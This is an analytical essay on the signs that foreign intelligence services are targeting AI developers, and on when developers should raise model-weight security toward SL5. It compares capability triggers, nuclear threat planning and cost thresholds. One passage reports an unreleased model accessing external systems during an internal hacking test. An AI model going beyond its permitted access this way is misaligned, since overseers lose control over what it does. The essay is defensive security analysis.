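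Anthropic's argument has limits. The company chose its most striking cases, and one of the students was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company, so the group may have been closer to professionals than the word "undergraduates" suggests. Anthropic also noted that none of the operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. Such a technique would still be good evidence of a very capable state, but new techniques are rare. Stone considered only two of the 58 zero-days in 2021 novel. Attackers were already succeeding with familiar methods then, so an ordinary-looking attack was never good evidence that the attacker was unimportant.

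AI also makes it easy for a state to attack companies that it does not care much about. CrowdStrike found a Chinese state-backed group, Vapor Panda, using Artex, the same AI tool that hackers are suspected of using against the CIA and FBI. Kapko (2026) reports in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries and compromised about 140 of them in 11 days. Hackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, but with Artex the rate could exceed 1,500.

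Vapor Panda's victims included foreign ministries and an American semiconductor company. A state had attacked each of them, but being one of 200 targets in less than two weeks does not suggest that a victim was a high priority. The tool, Artex, doesn't identify the attacker either, since CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* describes an unknown group using it against South Korean financial organisations.

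#### Choice of target, persistence and human effort

The choice of target is still informative because people usually make it. Anthropic found that even in highly automated operations, humans kept control of which organisations to attack and reviewed what they had stolen. But the choice of target shows only that somebody wants what the developer has. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model. Every attempt failed, and Anthropic judged that the motive was money.

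Persistence has become weaker evidence, since software can keep trying for months with almost no effort from the attacker. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that renewed its stolen access automatically. A thousand identical login attempts may come from a program that somebody forgot to switch off. Persistence is stronger evidence when the attacker fails, learns from the failure and returns with a different plan, although AI agents are getting better at this too.

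Human effort has held up best as a sign of priority because it is still in limited supply. GTG-10007's agents scanned foreign governments in several regions, but its operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China. A foreign ministry that counted the scans could easily have mistaken itself for one of the group's top targets.

A developer can look for signs that a person has taken an interest. If an intruder runs 1,500 commands an hour and then slows to 30 after opening a folder on model training, a human may have taken over from software. An attacker could fake this by slowing the software down, but the months that an intelligence officer spends getting to know an engineer are much harder to fake.

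### Ranking the five kinds of evidence

The table below ranks the five kinds of evidence on three criteria, with 1 the best. Specificity means how well the evidence identifies one developer as a target of intelligence services. Timeliness means how early it usually arrives. Resistance to deception means how hard it would be for a foreign service to hide the evidence, fake it or make someone else appear responsible. The ranks are judgements about typical cases. The last row covers only private notifications that name a developer, because public warnings would rank last for specificity.

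| Kind of evidence | Specificity | Timeliness | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and impersonation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Approaches to people, and insiders | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Abuse of accounts | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Intrusion into infrastructure and suppliers | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Private government notification | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The criteria conflict most sharply over notifications, which are the most specific evidence, but the developer can't control when they come, and they may come after the theft. Phishing often comes early but is less specific, since anyone can send an email and copy another group's methods.

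Approaches to people rank second on every criterion, which makes them the best evidence overall. The woman at the gym had to appear in person and seems to have learned something about the engineer beforehand. She could have lied about which country she worked for, if she worked for one at all, but somebody still spent time on one Google employee. A company whose staff are afraid to report such approaches should rank this evidence much lower.

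Account abuse is the least specific sign because rival companies have their own reasons to copy a model. It is also easy to misidentify who is responsible, as with the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude. Intrusions rank in the middle because the most useful evidence, what an intruder looked for once inside, tends to come late.

A foreign service will usually want to seem less interested than it is, so it may use criminals' tools or hide one important target among two hundred unimportant ones. Occasionally it may want to seem more interested. A loud phishing campaign could occupy a security team while an insider copies files, and false hints about a spy could turn a company against its own researchers. A service could even prompt a false notification by sending a fake order through a channel it knows the Americans are reading, but it would risk revealing that it had discovered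 the interception.

In 2026 all five kinds of evidence were consistent with growing foreign interest in American AI companies, but they often pointed to different actors. Official warnings and account data pointed mainly to Chinese companies engaged in distillation. The OpenAI case raised questions about Saudi Arabia, and the most clearly attributed supplier attack was North Korean. IANS reports that the New York Times also found threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. A developer that prepared only for the threat in the official warnings would watch its customer accounts for Chinese distillers but might pay too little attention to the security of its conference rooms.

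The evidence can also conflict within a single company. For example, an investigator may warn that a foreign service wants the company's next model, while a year of logs contains nothing unusual. Using the earlier illustrative ratios, the warning multiplies the odds by 5 and the logs multiply them by 0.7, for a combined factor of 3.5. A 20 percent probability that the developer is a priority target would rise to about 47 percent. The logs would deserve more weight if tests had shown that the security team catches most intruders.

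## Deciding when a security level is obsolete

A developer that puts its chance of being a priority target at 47 percent still has to decide how to respond. More vetting and narrower access cost money and slow research, and the strongest protection takes years to build. The leading developers have published rules for when to raise security, but these depend almost entirely on what their models can do rather than on who is trying to steal them.

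### What makes developers raise security today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, pairs capability thresholds with protections. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 at two of these thresholds, one for novel chemical or biological weapons and one for automated AI research. For automated research, it wants security "calibrated to defend against the strongest plausible threat actors" that no credible safety regime restrains.

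That clause covers the attacker as well as the model, so a stronger attacker would in principle call for stronger security. But it applies only once a model has crossed the threshold, and it is a recommendation to the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Nothing in the policy would oblige Anthropic to respond if a foreign intelligence service made it a priority target.

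Anthropic also says in its *Transparency Hub* that it regularly updates its threat models for the "tactics, techniques, and procedures used by sophisticated threat actors". This covers how attackers work but not how badly they want to get in. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a non-binding plan from 2024 to search offices for hidden surveillance devices and to tailor the searches to "specific events, threats or incidents". This is the closest any of these texts comes to a trigger based on signs, and it applies only to office searches.

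Anthropic has also based security decisions on model capability in practice. In May 2025 it introduced a package of protections called ASL-3 (Anthropic's own label, not an exact equivalent of RAND's SL3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its best model at the time did not need these protections, but the company expected that an upcoming model might.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Reaching High triggers security controls, according to a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI added such controls in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In September 2026, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking, which required stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

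OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, commits it to monitoring so that "controls adapt to changing risks and operational needs". OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, and the factors it may consider include model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry, so a theft from a competitor could lead to a change. The listed factors do not include evidence that OpenAI itself has become a target, although "changing risks" is broad enough to include it.

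OpenAI's largest recent change came in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal hacking test. The company tightened security on its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and that it denied simply reacting to the incident. Although the danger came from OpenAI's own model, the case shows that a developer can change its security quickly after an alarming incident.

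Google DeepMind goes furthest in linking capability to RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo objected that an earlier version recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind revised the framework in September 2025 but still bases the recommended level on capability.

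All three developers may have confidential rules about threats. Anthropic, for example, removes details from its public security plans to avoid helping attackers. But a company can easily drop a commitment that outsiders can't read.

### How nuclear plants plan for an attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that American nuclear plants must be able to defeat, and calls this description the design basis threat. The public version describes well-trained people who are willing to kill and to die, attack through several entrances at once, and have help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret. Each plant designs its fences, guard posts and procedures to defeat these attackers, and the NRC stages a mock attack on it at least every three years.

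The NRC revises the description when its view of the threat changes. In February 1993 a man drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant, and later that month terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the description in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC expected worse attackers, although the reactors were no more dangerous than before. It ordered a tougher version in April 2003 and gave plants until October 2004 to comply.

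A developer could write a similar description of the attacker it plans for. It might assume a hundred people working for a year, with two zero-days and help from one of the company's engineers, but no armed break-in. Staff could then test the company's defences against the same attacker, whereas a phrase such as "sophisticated actors" lets each person imagine a different one. They could also compare signs of targeting with the description. If investigators found a professionally made listening device and the description assumed no physical surveillance, the description would be out of date, and the security level based on it might be too.

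The comparison has limits. Most importantly, the NRC can draw on the work of intelligence agencies, whereas a developer has only its own logs and whatever an agency chooses to share. American regulations also excuse nuclear plants from defending themselves against attacks by foreign governments, because that is the state's job, but a developer worried about priority targeting faces those attackers. Finally, a reactor stays much the same for decades, while a developer's most valuable model may be less than a year old.

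The NRC is also independent of the companies that pay for the guards. Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that the NRC's process made it look as if the agency had revised its description of the threat according to what the industry thought reasonable to defend against. A developer that writes its own description of the attacker will be tempted to imagine one it can already defeat. Outsiders could help prevent this, and former officials should at least know when an imagined attacker is too weak. Constantin reports that Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

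### Why the upgrade may come too late

Nuclear plants did not have to meet the new standard until just over three years after the September 2001 attacks, even though they already had fences and armed guards. A developer that wants to reach SL5 has much further to go.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would involve. Their task force now aims for 2028 or 2029. It does not expect every developer to operate at SL5 permanently. It wants a developer that has prepared to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of choosing to, so the draft concentrates on the requirements that take longest to meet.

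The draft would require anyone with network access to protected material to work in rooms built to the US government's standards for secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices and usually no windows. It also calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. Current commercial chips fall short, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to develop, so developers have to approach chip makers while a chip's design can still be changed.

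Some requirements might prevent a developer from working as it does now. The draft limits how fast data can leave the isolated area that holds the weights, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. That could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Because such questions are unresolved, 2028 or 2029 is better treated as a goal than a forecast.

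In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before its July 2027 target for achieving "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, though most of the effort went into measuring lost productivity rather than into physical security, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). Anthropic now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon.

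A simple calculation shows the danger of waiting. Suppose a developer has a 3 percent chance each month of becoming a priority target, and an upgrade takes 24 months. The chance that it becomes one before the upgrade is finished is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^24 = 1 − 0.48 = 52 percent.

The 3 percent is illustrative. The table gives results for other monthly chances and lead times (the time between deciding on an upgrade and having it in place).

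| Monthly chance | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 30% |
| 3% | 17% | 31% | 52% | 67% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% | 84% |

At a monthly chance of 3 percent, the developer would have to finish a shielded data centre in less than three and a half months to keep the total risk below 10 percent, and no one can build one that quickly.

The calculation assumes that the chance of becoming a priority target is the same every month, but it probably jumps when a developer releases an unusually good model or when a government cuts off legal access to one. Even a top-priority operation may take years to steal anything, so a developer that upgrades its security a few months late may still be in time.

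A developer that does nothing until it becomes a target would be without the new protection for the whole 24 months, even if it noticed on the first day. With the slow parts already in place, it would wait six months. This is why Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, recommends building the tools for SL5 before anyone is sure they are needed. He writes that if American national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

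### A rule for when to act

A developer should pay for an upgrade when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability that the developer is a priority target while the new protection is in use, and r is how much the upgrade would reduce the chance of a successful theft if the developer is a priority target. If the upgrade would cut a priority attacker's chance of success from 50 to 30 percent, r is 0.2. L is the loss from a theft, and C is the full cost of the upgrade, including slower research.

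Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the upgrade is worth its cost. With a cost of $300 million, a loss of $10 billion and an r of 0.2, this threshold is 300 ÷ (0.2 × 10,000), or 15 percent. These inputs are invented too, and changing them can change the threshold a lot.

| Case | Cost (C) | Loss (L) | Cut in chance of theft (r) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
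| Starting example | $300 million | $10 billion | 0.2 | 15% |
| Upgrade works half as well | $300 million | $10 billion | 0.1 | 30% |
| Cost triples | $900 million | $10 billion | 0.2 | 45% |
| Smaller loss, counting only the company's own | $300 million | $2 billion | 0.2 | 75% |
| Larger loss, counting harm to the country | $300 million | $100 billion | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Complete SL5 data centre | $20 billion | $100 billion | 0.4 | 50% |
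| Fewer people with access to one project | $5 million | $10 billion | 0.02 | 2.5% |

The choice of whose losses to count matters more than anything else in the table. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm from an attack on its models. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to upgrade later than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, because security slows a developer down relative to its rivals. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks the government should own them. If an attack would lose a company $10 billion, building such a facility alone would not be worth the cost even if the attack were certain.

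A developer that starts at 20 percent, as in the earlier example, is already past the first threshold and should begin the upgrade before it sees any signs. If the upgrade were half as effective, the threshold would be 30 percent, and phishing of selected staff, which raised the estimate to 33 percent, would be just enough to justify starting. At a threshold of 45 percent, the developer would wait for the private notification. Signs affect the decision only when they move the estimate across the threshold, so a security team should work out roughly where its threshold is before debating whether the probability is 33 or 38 percent.

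Lead time raises the rule's threshold. If half the danger of theft falls in the two years before the upgrade is finished, the upgrade can prevent thefts only in the other half, so r drops to 0.1 and the threshold doubles. The later a developer starts, the weaker the case for the project looks, even as the danger grows. Buying the slow parts early is a better response than giving up on the upgrade.

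Suppose the developer could spend $60 million on designs, land and hardware orders that shorten a later upgrade from 24 months to 6. Suppose also that a priority attacker's chance of success is spread evenly over three years. The preparation then adds 18 months of protection, which is half of the period and so is worth half of r. The threshold is 60 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 × 10,000), or 6 percent, even if none of the $60 million reduces the later bill. A developer can therefore have good reason to reserve the site even if it is far from convinced that it is a priority target.

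### Quick steps and slow ones

According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta's superintelligence team has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

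OpenAI's separate rules for private meeting rooms make it harder to hide a recorder in one, as Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly did. But the Financial Times report, as relayed, does not establish that OpenAI introduced the rules because of that case. The company had hired Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, to run corporate security more than a year before anyone found the recorder.

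Tents and turnstiles are cheap, and a company can remove them in a weekend. They won't stop a foreign intelligence service that can reach the servers over the network, but they are worth having even if the probability that the company is a priority target is only 2.5 percent, so a weak sign can be enough to justify them. Building a new data centre requires much stronger evidence, or a decision to prepare before the evidence arrives.

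The table lists proposed responses to the signs a developer might see. No single sign is conclusive, so the developer should start the slow steps only when its overall estimate passes the threshold for those steps.

| Sign | Quick, reversible steps | Slow steps to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phishing of one research team | Give fewer people access to the team's work; require physical sign-in keys | A separate network for the project |
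| Several unexplained approaches to the same staff | Move sensitive meetings to controlled rooms; search them for devices; offer confidential help | Soundproofed offices; a full vetting programme |
| Large-scale distillation | Verify customers; hide the model's reasoning; compare dates with other signs | None on this sign alone |
| An intruder who looked for weights or training code | Replace passwords and keys; suspend remote access; lower limits on outgoing data | Hardware that limits how fast weights can leave |
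| A supplier breach aimed only at the developer | Cut the supplier's connection; inspect recent deliveries | A second supplier; chips with stronger built-in security |
| Private notice that a service wants the next model | Apply the relevant steps above to that project; delay its training | Orders for SL5 buildings and hardware; a request for government help |

A developer can begin vetting the few people who have access to the weights within weeks, but a programme that covers thousands of staff takes much longer. Vetting is also harder to reverse than it looks, because the employer still knows about people's debts and relatives after the programme ends.

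Some quick steps can warn the attacker. If a developer suddenly locks down one project, an insider there will notice and may leave with whatever he has. The security team may do better to introduce the change as part of a routine upgrade for several teams or, if investigators ask, to watch for a few days first. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys such as fake model weights, which are useful because honest employees have little reason to touch them.

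### Whether capability should decide alone

The strongest objection to relying on these signs is that they come too late. A well-run operation may leave none until the weights have been stolen, and a developer that waits for proof will start a two-year security upgrade after the theft. A developer can act earlier if it bases the decision on model capability. It usually knows months ahead that it will train a much better model, can test the model when it is ready, and can know that somebody would want to steal it without detecting any spying.

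Anthropic's latest decision supports this view. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was willing to accept a real commercial cost for a model that did not yet exist.

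The delay also adds an option missing from the usual argument over security levels. A developer that cannot strengthen its security in time can postpone creating the model it needs to protect. Six weeks is enough to narrow access, fix known weaknesses and perhaps vet a few dozen people, but far too short to build anything in the SL5 draft.

A model's capabilities should set the minimum level of security, and a year without signs of targeting should never excuse a developer from the security its next model requires. These signs are still useful because capability thresholds leave out much of what interests a foreign intelligence service.

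Most thresholds measure the harm someone could do with the model. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal the weights hardly affected it. That argument is sensible for biological weapons, but it doesn't address the risk of an engineer passing the weights to a foreign government that wants to catch up.

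Capability tests don't cover every secret a developer holds. Linwei Ding took chip and data centre designs from Google, and no test of Google's models would have flagged them. Two developers with equally good models may also face different dangers, because one has a training method that a particular government lacks or a customer that the government wants to spy on. A government's interest can rise while the model stays the same, for instance after new export controls.

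The capability trigger is also less definite than it looks. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold work for the company that wants to release the model. Signs of targeting, such as a phone call from the FBI or a recorder behind a television, are harder to redefine.

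The best arrangement is to let either trigger raise security. The developer would then upgrade when a model crosses a capability threshold, even if the security logs show nothing suspicious, or when signs of targeting push its estimate of the threat past a set level, even if the model has passed every capability test. The signs can also show which project, building or supplier needs protection first, which a test of the model cannot do.

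A developer would still have to notice the signs. In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it may "at some point in the future" be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers", but it did not explain how it would recognise that point. If a developer put a second trigger in writing, somebody would at least have to check for it on a fixed date every quarter.

### False alarms and suspicion of staff

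A developer that follows the rule will usually act on false alarms. If ten developers each have a 15 percent chance of being a priority target and all ten upgrade, eight or nine of them will each have spent $300 million defending against an attack that was never coming. They were still right to upgrade, just as a homeowner is right to insure a house that doesn't burn down. Boards should accept this before the first alarm, because otherwise they will treat an unneeded upgrade as a blunder and the security chief will hesitate next time.

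Frequent alarms do more damage. In the earlier example, 40 percent of developers that were not priority targets had selected staff targeted by phishing each year. If every such campaign led to a general lockdown, an ordinary developer would be locked down in two years out of five, and its researchers would soon find ways around the rules. Quick steps should therefore apply only to the project or team concerned and end on a set date, such as 90 days later, unless someone renews them.

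Employees born abroad may be harmed most. After an alarm about Chinese or Saudi intelligence, a developer may be tempted to watch its Chinese or Saudi staff. Suppose it has 1,000 employees from a country of concern, one of whom is a spy, and its screening catches 90 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 51 people, about 50 of them innocent. The developer would humiliate those 50 for a 90 percent chance of flagging the spy, and it would not have screened anyone recruited from another country.

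People treated this way may also leave. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, over alleged communist sympathies. It kept him under restrictions for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. His work there probably helped China more than any theft of documents from his laboratory would have.

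Vetting by access avoids the worst of this. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels by what they can access, with deeper checks at each higher level. Only people at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. An engineer from Ohio and an engineer from Shanghai with the same access would face the same checks. Those with relatives under a hostile government may still need extra help, such as a confidential contact and visa assistance.

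### Who may lower the level again

A year without an incident is poor evidence that a developer is safe, and the developer's security rules may be the reason nothing happened. The developer will still want to relax those rules sooner or later, because they annoy researchers, slow down releases, and can look pointless after a year without an incident.

A developer should keep a finished upgrade for as long as it is worth its running cost, which is much lower than the original cost. If the upgrade costs $20 million a year to run, cuts a priority attacker's yearly chance of success by 10 percentage points, and protects against a loss of $10 billion, it is worth keeping as long as the probability that the developer is a priority target is above 2 percent. A developer that upgraded when it put that probability at 15 percent should therefore keep the upgrade if its estimate falls to 12 percent.

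Lowering the security level should require more people's approval than raising it. The head of security should be able to take quick protective steps alone, at any hour, and explain them afterwards. Reversing a major protection should require the agreement of the board and of someone with no stake in the next release, along with a written account of which signs have gone away and how well the team could detect them if they were still there.

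Anthropic's existing rules cover part of this. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. It also reports noteworthy changes in its protections in the risk reports it issues every three to six months.

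The May 2025 change shows why publication alone may not be enough. Anthropic removed the two kinds of insider from its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It announced the change and gave its reasons, which may have been sound. But outsiders could not tell whether the company had reconsidered the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet in time. A waiting period of, say, three months between approving a lower standard and using it would make the second explanation easier to dismiss.

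A government that has shared a warning should also have a say, because it may know that the danger has not passed. It need not reveal why. If the developer asks whether it can safely reopen a project and the investigator advises it to wait, the developer should treat that advice as another sign and raise its estimate of the threat.
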